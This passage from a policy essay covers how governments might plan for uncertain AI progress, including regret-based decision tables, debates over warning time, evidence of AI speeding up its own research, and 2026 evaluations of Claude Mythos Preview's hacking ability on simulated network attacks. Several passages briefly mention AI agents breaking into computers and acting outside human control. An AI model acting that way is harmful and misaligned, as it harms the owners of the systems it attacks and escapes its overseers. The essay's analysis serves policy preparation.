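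The method's best-known success story comes from the oil company Shell, as Dewar and colleagues retell it from a book by Peter Schwartz. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic, and the project assumed that gas prices would stay high. Prices might fall if relations with the Soviet Union improved, because Europe could then drop its informal limit on Soviet gas. Shell's planners named politicians, including Mikhail Gorbachev, whose rise would signal such a change. Shell also tried to make the platform cheaper and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices later fell, it could buy reserves at half the price of six months earlier. Schwartz had led scenario planning at Shell, so this is partly a participant's account, and nobody knows how many similar exercises produced no benefit.

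Hedging can undermine shaping. Dewar and colleagues compare this conflict to meeting a wild animal. The right shaping action is to stand still and look fierce, but hedging by backing away to get a head start may provoke an attack. Similarly, if a government asked AI companies to share their test results voluntarily while openly drafting powers to seize their data centres, the companies might stop sharing.

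### Choosing an option that does tolerably in many futures

Assumption-based planning improves a plan but does not show which of several plans to choose. Robust decision making, another RAND method, helps with that choice. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) proposed it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* for cases of deep uncertainty, including those where people also disagree about which outcomes are desirable. The book recommends looking for a plan that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of futures, rather than following the usual practice of finding the best plan for the most likely future.

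The analyst lists the available actions, the uncertainties outside anyone's control and the measures of success, then writes down how they might affect one another. A computer uses these to generate hundreds to millions of futures. The analyst proposes a plan, the computer searches for futures in which the plan fails, and the analyst changes it and tries again. The biggest danger is a set of futures that is too narrow, so Lempert and colleagues advise including some that may turn out to be impossible.

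They measure failure by regret, the difference between how a plan performs in a given future and how the best available plan would have performed in it. For plan *j* in future *f*:

regret(*j*, *f*) = best performance of any plan in *f* − performance of *j* in *f*.

When plans are judged by cost, a plan's regret in a given future is its cost minus the lowest cost achievable in that future. A robust plan has small regret in many futures, ideally even when judged by people with different values.

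*Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to the mix of munitions the United States should buy, and found one strategy that was robust over a wide range of futures. AI is harder to model than munitions because there is no accepted account of how investment, computing power and new ideas turn into dangerous capabilities. A planner can still work through a small version of the method by hand.

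### A worked example

Suppose a government can wait, prepare modestly or run a full programme. It considers three futures, in which AI progress plateaus, continues steadily or becomes rapid. The costs below are invented figures in billions of pounds, and include both the preparations and any damage that still occurs.

| Option | Plateau | Steady progress | Rapid progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
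| Wait | 0 | 20 | 100 | 70 |
| Modest preparation | 3 | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Full programme | 25 | 27 | 30 | 25 |

If progress is rapid, the full programme costs least, at 30. Waiting would cost 100, a regret of 70, while modest preparation would carry a regret of 20. The full programme's largest regret is 25, the amount the government would have spent unnecessarily if progress reached a plateau. A planner who wants to minimise the largest possible regret would choose modest preparation.

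The planner did not need probabilities for that, but can use them as a check. Let *p* be the chance of rapid progress, and suppose the other two futures are equally likely. Modest preparation then costs 6.5 + 43.5*p* on average, and the full programme costs 26 + 4*p*. Modest preparation is cheaper on average when *p* is below 19.5 ÷ 39.5, or about 49 per cent. Waiting is never the cheapest option if the other two futures are equally likely. It becomes the cheapest only if a plateau is very likely. With a 5 per cent chance of rapid progress, the chance of a plateau would have to exceed about 92 per cent.

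The answer depends heavily on the costs, as a few changes show.

| Change to the costs | Smaller largest regret | Full programme is cheapest on average when rapid progress is likelier than |
|---|---|---|
| None | Modest (20 against 25) | 49% |
| Modest preparation costs 60 under rapid progress | Full (25 against 30) | 39% |
| Full programme costs only 15 on a plateau | Full (17 against 20) | 42% |
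| Under rapid progress, waiting costs 200 and modest preparation 100 | Full (25 against 70) | 22% |
| Full programme works badly and costs 45 under rapid progress | Modest (5 against 25) | 80% |

The figure a government can control most is the cost of the full programme in the plateau scenario. It can reduce that cost by filling the programme with measures that would be useful anyway, such as better backups or more staff who can restore networks, which also makes the programme easier to justify. The last change shows why ministers should ask for evidence that the full programme would work before paying for it. An expensive programme that barely reduces the damage is hard to defend even if rapid progress is likely.

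Choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret has known faults. It gives the same answer whether rapid progress has a 1 per cent or a 90 per cent chance, and Lempert and colleagues note that it can give too much weight to unlikely disasters. Adding an option that the rule rejects can also change which of the other options it selects. Suppose a crash programme costs 60 on a plateau, 60 under steady progress and 20 under rapid progress. Its largest regret is 60, so the rule rejects it. But it lowers the best achievable cost under rapid progress from 30 to 20, which raises the largest regret of modest preparation to 30. The largest regret of the full programme stays at 25, so the rule now selects the full programme instead of modest preparation.

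For these reasons, the regret table is more useful for finding out what people disagree about than for making the decision. Lempert and colleagues also say that robustness does not suit everyone. A leader who believes the country must win an AI race no matter what cares mostly about the few futures in which it wins, and would reasonably reject a plan chosen for being tolerable in every future.

### What a planner can take from forecasts

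Forecasts of very capable AI differ by decades. A 2022 survey of 738 researchers estimated a 50 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2059, according to *Policy makers should plan for superintelligent AI, even if it never happens*, an unsigned opinion article in TyN Magazine. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report that some leading AI companies claim to be on track for human-level AI as early as 2027. They add that companies may have reasons to exaggerate, though some independent experts consider similar dates plausible and prediction markets also suggest they are.

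Part of the gap comes from definitions. The survey asked when machines could do every task, including plumbing and nursing, better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming no serious disruption to scientific work. CIGI's definition of AGI requires only expert work at a computer, so both dates could be right. The survey also predates the release of ChatGPT, and forecast dates have generally moved earlier since then.

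The scenario sets have a similar problem. In the British set's middle trajectory, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030. Some people would call that AGI, but officials present it as what happens if current progress continues, whereas CIGI's scenarios associate AGI with accelerating progress. Before using a forecast, a planner should find out what the system must be able to do, whether that includes physical work, and whether the date depends on a condition such as AGI being possible at all.

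Averaging forecasts can also mislead. In a 2009 survey, the most common answer was that AI with the intelligence of a Nobel Prize winner would arrive by the 2020s, and the next most common was after 2100 or never. An average of those answers would give a date that neither group expected. A plan for that date would come far too late if the first group were right and would be unnecessary if the second were. Cass-Beggs and da Mota point to Metaculus, a forecasting website, for the current spread of predicted dates.

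Planners can use conflicting forecasts, because these may lead to the same decision. In the worked example, someone who gives rapid progress a 10 per cent chance and someone who gives it 40 per cent should both choose modest preparation, so they can begin preparing without settling their disagreement. If their estimates were 30 and 70 per cent, the disagreement would affect the decision, and better evidence would be worth paying for.

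### Five problems that need no date

RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd avoided the question of timing. They set out five problems that AGI would create for national security, whenever it came:

- a sudden military advantage from a "wonder weapon"
- a broader shift in power between countries
- non-experts who gain the ability to make weapons of mass destruction
- AI systems that act on their own, outside human control
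- instability as countries race or fear one another's progress

A planner can use the list to check a proposal for side effects. For example, restricting open-weight models might keep dangerous knowledge from non-experts, but it could also concentrate power in the few companies and countries with the best closed models. RAND advises against tailoring a strategy too closely to any one of the five problems, because the remedy for one can worsen another. A crash programme, for instance, can provoke a race.

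The list gives no probabilities or priorities, so a finance ministry cannot use it to decide how much to spend. It is most useful at the start of planning, when a department has thought carefully about one of the five dangers but very little about the rest.

### Which future should a government plan for?

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue for preparing for the hardest cases. They point to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, each of which overturned an American president's foreign policy. Officials could see many of the forces behind these events beforehand but mostly failed to plan for the hardest form they might take. Chorev and Predd are less certain about AI than their title suggests. They call for "humility and caution" about competing strategies, and want leaders to be ready to adapt whether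 or not they expect much from AI.

The case for this view is strongest when waiting could lead to much larger losses than overpreparing. In the worked example, a government that waits could face a regret of 70, while one that overprepares could face at most 25. Cass-Beggs and da Mota similarly argue that even a 5 per cent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plan. The worked example partly supports them. If rapid progress has a 5 per cent chance and the other futures are equally likely, waiting costs 14.5 on average, modest preparation 8.7 and the full programme 26.2. On these figures, a small chance of disaster justifies modest preparation but not the full programme.

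There are two good objections to planning for the worst. First, Chorev and Predd's examples are all shocks that happened, and a fair test would also count the disasters that governments prepared for but that never happened. Second, people who agree to assume the worst can still want opposite policies, because they may have different futures in mind. A government might want to halt development if the worst case is an AI that escapes control, but speed it up if the worst case is a rival with a decisive weapon.

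*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that the United States should not adopt policies "built solely on speculative fears", but that waiting to see what happens would be "woefully inadequate" for many risks because remedies take time to develop. It recommends that government learn more about AI, become able to change policy quickly, practise responding to incidents and make contingency plans for a range of AI risks. These steps don't require government to spend heavily on preparing for one future, and most would be useful in any of them.

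This approach is weakest when the work cannot be hurried. Even a government that can sign a prepared regulation in a day would need much longer to replace the computers in every hospital. CNAS's own point about slow remedies implies that some expensive work has to begin while the evidence is still thin. Dewar's rule about warning and speed helps identify that work.

Others object to planning around AGI at all. Officials have limited time, and planning for superintelligence leaves less of it for problems that harm people now, such as AI-assisted fraud and biased benefit decisions. Imagining catastrophe may also make drastic measures seem reasonable, such as emergency powers that stay in force after the fear has passed. The British scenarios partly support this view. In one of them, Open Frontier, the serious harm comes from wide use of AI that is not much better than today's, and a department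 focused on take-off could miss that harm.

The TyN article replies that planning for superintelligence need not mean ignoring bias, disinformation or job losses, because a superintelligence could make all of them worse. Some measures, such as better monitoring of AI models, help with both kinds of harm, but a secure bunker for advanced chips does nothing for someone whose benefits an algorithm has wrongly stopped. A finance ministry can identify many of the measures that help with present harms by asking what each budget item would achieve if AI stopped improving tomorrow. On the risk of overreaction, CNAS argues that a disaster nobody had prepared for would lead to a worse overreaction, much as nuclear accidents set back nuclear power for decades. The comparison is plausible, but it is only an analogy.

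Much of the dispute is about whether a government can start small and speed up in time. Lempert and colleagues favour such adaptive plans, and in their main example, on global sustainable development, they found that no fixed strategy was robust. Suppose the government in the worked example adds a fourth option, which is to prepare modestly, spend another 2 on watching for signposts and on contracts that let it expand quickly, and move to the full programme if the signposts appear. This costs 5 on a plateau, 12 under steady progress and 38 under rapid progress. Its largest regret is 8, far lower than that of any of the original three.

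But if the signposts appear too late, the cost under rapid progress is 52, and the government would have done slightly better with modest preparation alone. The extra 2 saves 14 when progress is rapid and the warning works, so it is worth paying only if the chance of both is above one in seven. With a 30 per cent chance of rapid progress, the warning would have to work nearly half the time.

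## The arguments over how much warning governments would get

A plan that starts small and expands when signposts appear works only if the signposts appear in time. Some people who study AI expect almost no warning, while others expect years of it because new technology usually spreads slowly. Scholars of surprise attack raise the possibility that governments will get a warning and fail to act on it.

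The disagreement affects what a government should pay for. The shorter the warning, the more of the preparations that take a long time have to start now. If leaders are likely to ignore a warning, better monitoring will help very little, and it matters more to agree in advance who will act and on what evidence.

### The case for expecting little warning

The best-known version of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI. His *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) draws on an experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in a form. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10 per cent of the time. The students with company could see the smoke too, but they were afraid of looking foolish.

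In a passage that Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?* reproduces, Yudkowsky points out that visible smoke is a better sign of a fire than a ringing alarm. The alarm's advantage is that everyone hears it at once, so nobody risks embarrassment by leaving. He thinks no event will do the same for AGI. Experts will still disagree about what each new achievement means, and an official who reacts early will look as foolish as someone who runs from a little smoke.

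Yudkowsky also argues that major technologies have often seemed decades away, even to leading scientists, five years before they arrived. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903. Some AI researchers made the opposite mistake in the 1960s, when they expected machines to match people within a generation. This history shows that experts' predicted dates are unreliable, but not that they are usually too late.

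Secrecy is a second reason to expect little warning. When a developer deploys a system internally, part of the warning time can pass before any official knows the system is in use.

The third reason is that AI may speed up its own development. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the British research organisation GovAI, explains how this could happen. Only thousands of people now do frontier AI research. If AI systems could do the same work, companies could run enough copies to add the equivalent of millions of researchers, who would then help build better systems. Years of progress might take months or less, which many people call an "intelligence explosion".

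In September 2026, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic urged governments to act on this possibility (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, expects AI to start improving much faster within a year or two (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

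### The case for expecting time to adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will change the world at roughly the speed of earlier technologies. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* separates invention, which produces new methods and capabilities, from innovation, which turns them into products, and diffusion, in which people adopt the products and adapt to them. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, illustrates this with law firms. A new language model is an invention, a research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many firms adopt the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor consider most advances in generative AI so far to be inventions.

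Each stage takes time because people have to test the product, change how they work and decide who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan also warns that a high score on a test does not show that a product is useful. If the effects of AI depend on adoption, a government can watch them build up in offices and hospitals, even if the model itself appeared without warning.

Smooth trends in capability would provide further warning. If a model's test scores rise steadily as developers use more computing power, planners can extend the trend to estimate when a worrying skill will appear.

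Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes a related argument about misuse in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, advising governments to make the most of "adaptation buffers". As The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* explains, a buffer is the time society has to adapt after someone first demonstrates a capability, usually at high cost, and before it becomes cheap and widespread.

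The length of a buffer depends on the attacker's budget. Suppose an AI-assisted attack costs £100,000 when researchers first demonstrate it, and the cost halves every four months. A hostile state can afford it immediately. A gang with £10,000 would wait about 13 months, and a teenager with £100 about 40 months. If the cost halves every two months instead, the waits fall to about 7 and 20 months. Toner's argument is therefore most reassuring about attackers with little money, and offers almost no reassurance about a hostile state.

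People who expect ample warning also stress the burdens of acting too soon. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* uses the example of nuclear weapons. Controlling them has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and the controls have been somewhat enforceable only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. A government that tried to control AI in the same way could face similar burdens and achieve less.

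### The case for expecting ignored warnings

American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, but the attack still came as a surprise. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at RAND, concluded that Americans did not see the signals amid the noise, according to RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019). The signals were the information that pointed to the attack, and the noise was the much larger amount that pointed elsewhere or meant nothing. Historians can pick out the signals easily because they know what happened next.

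Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote the foreword to her book, put more weight on how people and organisations behave. Officials may each assume that someone else is dealing with a danger, or spend too long arguing about it. Schelling also thought people cannot rise to an occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion–which is usually too late" (quoted in SKMurphy, *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

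The political scientist Richard Betts blamed leaders more directly. In *Surprise Attack*, he examined Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts, among other cases, and concluded that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders do not believe the warnings, rather than because intelligence services fail to give them. He also complained that researchers had concentrated on collecting better intelligence and neglected the harder problem of getting leaders to respond.

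The two explanations call for different remedies. If noise is the main problem, a government needs analysts who can tell which of a hundred AI test results matters. If disbelief is the main problem, ministers may ignore analysts who are right, so having ministers say in advance what evidence would persuade them would help more.

These cases are an imperfect guide to AI. Like Chorev and Predd's examples, they are disasters that happened, so they include few warnings that leaders were right to ignore. They also involved a definite enemy, which a loss of control over AI may not.

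### Does progress come gradually or in jumps?

Broad measures of AI capability have risen fairly smoothly, which supports the people who expect warning before trouble arrives. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, have risen by nearly the same amount each time the computing power used to train models is multiplied by a given factor.

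But an average that rises smoothly can hide a sudden change in what a model can do. Suppose an attack takes twenty steps, and every one must succeed. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete the attack 12 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it will succeed 82 per cent of the time. A test of single steps would show only a modest improvement, even though the attack had gone from usually failing to usually working.

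*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. For planners, the speed of the change matters more than whether AI counts as normal, because a slow transformation leaves time to respond even if it is unlike anything before it.

Records of past forecasts could help settle how much warning governments would get. Before each new model appears, forecasters could predict its success rate on specific dangerous tasks from the results of earlier models. If their predictions were usually close, governments could rely more on trends. If they predicted the broad index of capabilities well but the dangerous tasks badly, a smooth trend in the index would give governments little warning of dangerous capabilities.

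### Is AI speeding up its own development?

A trend is also a poor guide if progress is accelerating. According to GovAI, Anthropic has reported that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent five months earlier.

That does not mean research became 26 times faster, or even twice as fast. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, a project would take three-quarters as long, so research would go only a third faster. In September Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling of its pace. Its documentation for two models released that autumn gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times for one and about 1.7 times for the other, as the blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

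More recently, METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

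METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the test scores are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI may improve faster than at messier work.

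Even if AI has doubled the pace, the acceleration may not keep itself going. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration "self-sustaining" if progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. In their model this happens when

return on research × research gain from better AI × AI gain from better algorithms > 1.

They set the return on research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last term at 6.5, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score on the Epoch index. The middle term must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

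Cunningham and colleagues tested this by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic staff had said in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent per point, which makes the whole product roughly 0.6, too low for the feedback to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also think the feedback is getting stronger.

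Newer survey answers suggest the threshold might be close. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model in October said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If the newer model scored less than about 5 points higher than Mythos 5, that doubling would exceed the threshold of 15 per cent per point. But this would be a weak basis for declaring the threshold crossed, because METR regarded these informal polls as very weak evidence and a faster engineer does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

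METR's doubling and the paper's result are compatible, because a company can move much faster by combining AI assistance with more staff and chips, even if its progress would slow once staff and chips stopped growing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) makes the same distinction with a different model. It uses the ratio of how much an AI improvement speeds up later research to how quickly further progress gets harder. If the ratio is above 1, improvements compound from one generation of models to the next.

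Burtsev concludes that the compounding can begin before anyone notices, because just above the threshold it may be too slow to distinguish from ordinary progress. It can also begin across several companies without beginning in any one of them. Suppose two companies each have a ratio of 0.6 from their own research, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's published ideas and tools. Their combined ratio is 1.1, but an inspector who checked one company at a time would judge each of them safe.

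There are good reasons to think the acceleration might fade. Research may need more computing power for experiments than companies can supply, and AI may quickly use up the easy improvements. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the lower branches. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

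One METR experiment supports this view. It used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which participants had made training 33 times faster over 82 steps. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version of the training process and up to $10,000 each to spend, but they made only small further improvements, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The result may be weaker evidence about newer areas of research, where more of the easy improvements remain.

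On the other side, METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion. Two of the people who wrote the economics paper said in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

The best test would be to give comparable research teams different generations of AI and measure how much each team produces, instead of asking staff how productive they feel. Companies would also have to publish how much they spend on people, experiments and running AI for research. If progress kept accelerating while staff and computing power grew more slowly, the case for self-sustaining acceleration would be much stronger. If the pace returned to its earlier level, 2026 would look more like a temporary spurt. Such tests may become harder to run. *AI R&D-relevant model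 capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Does capability or adoption set the pace of harm?

Ordinary businesses have been slow to adopt AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine-tenths said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three years. A government worried mainly about mass unemployment can therefore expect to see at least some of the change before it is complete.

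Criminals face fewer delays in adopting AI. A hospital may take two years to buy an AI scheduling system, because it has to protect patients and train staff. Someone attacking the hospital can try a new model the day it comes out, and can accept a tool that fails nine times out of ten. Attackers still need skills and targets, which slows them somewhat, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much weaker for cyberattacks than for jobs.

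The risk of losing control of AI may depend little on how widely it is adopted. A developer's own agents can cause harm during testing, even if no customer has used the model, as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed. If AI research accelerates, the most capable systems may also remain inside the company that built them during their most important months.

This disagreement is easier to settle than the one about self-acceleration. For each dangerous capability, a government could record when someone first demonstrated it, when an attacker first used it and when serious harm followed. If the intervals were usually several years, the speed of adoption would be determining how soon harm arrives. Even a few intervals of weeks would show that some plans cannot depend on slow adoption.

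### How much do developers reveal?

Anthropic let METR see scores for unreleased models, estimates of the company's progress and other sensitive data, and let it publish an unwelcome conclusion. That is more openness than a government could have expected under complete secrecy. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

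According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because a public warning that explained exactly how to speed up AI development could shorten everyone's warning time, but that risk doesn't explain why a government shouldn't get the same information in private.

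The assessment also shows how much the public could miss. According to Zvi, someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. The acceleration became clear only when METR included Anthropic's unreleased models. The earliest of the three recent ones finished training in July, and the public read about it in November, though officials may have known sooner.

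One invited review of one company cannot show how developers behave in general. A better test would compare when staff at each leading developer first found a serious capability with when a government learned of it. If the gap were usually a few days, internal deployment would be a much weaker reason to expect governments to be surprised. Outsiders cannot currently make this comparison because only the companies know when their staff found each capability.

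### Will leaders act on unclear evidence?

Even people with the same data can disagree about whether a warning has arrived. Anthropic had set its own early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low but, unlike the company, thought the models had plausibly crossed that threshold. This disagreement is close to what Yudkowsky predicted.

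Governments sometimes act without certainty, as US officials did in December 2026 when they sped up the move to new encryption. But they already had a replacement, a schedule, and an agency with the authority to speed it up, so they had much less to decide than they would in an incident nobody had planned for.

The International AI Safety Report, which independent experts from many countries write for governments, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but one that waits for stronger evidence may act too late to protect people. More research can reduce the uncertainty, but it takes time.

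Suppose a government can spend £100 million now on a measure that would prevent £1 billion of damage from a danger that has a 20 per cent chance of being real. It could instead wait six months for a perfect test and pay for the measure only if the danger is real. Waiting would cost £20 million on average, plus the expected damage of £200 million multiplied by the chance that a measure begun six months later comes too late to help. Waiting is cheaper if that chance is below 40 per cent.

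The answer changes if the test is poor. If it detects a real danger only half the time, and the government does nothing when the test finds nothing, waiting costs at least £110 million on average, even if the result is certain to arrive in time. So before a minister agrees to wait, officials should explain what evidence they expect, when it will come and how often it would miss a real danger. Wanting more evidence is a weak reason for delay if nobody has commissioned a test that could change the decision.

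*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* studies a similar choice for an intelligence analyst, who can alert a leader now or wait until the situation is clearer. The analyst has to judge how likely an attack is and how quickly the crisis is moving. The same evidence could justify waiting when a danger is growing slowly and raising the alarm when it is growing fast.

A government could find out whether leaders act in time by keeping a dated record of every serious warning about AI, what ministers decided and what happened next. The record would have to include false alarms, or it would have the same bias as the histories of surprise attack. It should also allow for partial success. Ikani argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warning outcomes range from full success to complete failure. For example, a minister might read a warning and order protection for hospitals but not for water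 companies.

### What a year's delay can mean

The costs of delay grow quickly when a capability keeps doubling. If a measure takes *T* months and something doubles every *d* months, the quantity grows by a factor of

2^(*T* ÷ *d*)

before the measure is ready. Estimates of how fast the length of task that AI can complete has been doubling have ranged from about seven months to about four, with the faster figure more recent.

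| Time the measure takes | Growth if it doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 24 months | 64-fold | 10.8-fold |

Suppose officials design a measure for models that can complete ten-hour tasks, and it takes a year to carry out. If task length grew at the faster rate, the newest models could by then complete 80-hour tasks. At the slower rate, they could complete tasks of about 33 hours. If the government first heard about the ten-hour models four months late, growth at the faster rate would bring the newest models to 160-hour tasks by the time the measure was ready.

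Self-acceleration would make this worse. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took three-quarters as long as the one before, the quantity would double nearly five times in the first year. It would grow about 28-fold, compared with 8-fold if every doubling took four months. Nobody has shown that AI is on such a path, and a small change in the assumed ratio makes a large difference to the result.

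None of these figures measures harm. A model that can do tasks eight times as long may not be eight times as dangerous. The increase may make no difference if criminals lack a target or defenders use the same model to fix weaknesses first, but it may matter a great deal if it makes a serious attack possible. If an attack requires a 60-hour task, models that start at ten hours will reach it in about 10 months at the faster rate and about 18 months at the slower one. A measure that takes 12 months to introduce would be roughly two months late at the faster rate and six months early at the slower one.

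Officials can reduce the damage from delay by designing the measure for the models they expect when it is finished, rather than those available when they start writing it, and by delivering the most useful part early. If a hospital network can isolate its oldest machines in three months, the models it faces then will be less than twice as capable on this metric as those it planned for, even if replacing the machines takes another two years.

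## How much warning recent cases gave

Several cases from 2026 have enough recorded dates to measure how much warning governments had. Five dates matter in each: when the capability appeared or the event happened, when the developer knew, when a government knew, when the public knew, and when officials first acted. Hardly any case has all five on record. Governments usually heard something about new models before criminals had anything comparable, which gave them some time to prepare. In some incidents they had none, because an AI system had broken into someone's computers before officials heard about it.

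### Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Anthropic kept the model from general release because of the model's skill at hacking, and started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. METR tested an early version in March, so Anthropic had a working model at least a week before the announcement. METR added the result to its public chart on 8 May, a month after the announcement.

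British officials already had a general warning. By 1 April the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had published joint work on using AI for cyber defence. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* mentions earlier research in which AI agents made rapid progress on realistic attacks. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, AISI also had early access to Mythos Preview, so some officials may have known what it could do before the public did.

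AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. On average it completed 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. An official tracking only the average would have seen a rise of just over a third and missed that a model could now sometimes finish the whole attack.

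AISI noted that the simulated network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but that nobody could yet say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

The UK government responded publicly on 15 April, eight days after the announcement, with an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). The two ministers wrote that Mythos was "substantially more capable" at attacking computer systems than any model AISI had tested before, and that AISI now believed frontier capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight. They asked boards to discuss the threat at their next meeting, obtain a government-backed certificate in basic security and join a free NCSC warning service.

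Ministers could move this quickly partly because they did not have to devise new measures. The letter says the steps are the same ones the government recommends against traditional attacks. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services the next week, and New Zealand's NCSC published *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) on 23 April, 16 days after the announcement.

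The letters from Ofcom and the ministers cited the same AISI tests but differed slightly in their message. Ofcom described the model as "incrementally more capable" at exploiting weaknesses, although it also called this a clear escalation. A company that read only one letter could have judged the urgency differently from a company that read only the other.

AISI's first results were out of date within weeks. On 13 May it reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished a second simulation, which the earlier version had never managed, in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). By then OpenAI had GPT-5.5, which some people considered equal to Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. If they were right, Anthropic was the only company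 with a model this good at hacking for at most about five weeks. According to Epoch AI, sceptics pointed out that the launch of GPT-5.5 did not cause a catastrophe.

By July, AISI was testing new models jointly with its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But the White House barred Britain from the newest models of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, then reversed the ban after the UK's AI minister lobbied against it, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*. Even a government with an excellent testing institute can lose its early warning if another government controls access to the models.

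### From High to Critical at OpenAI

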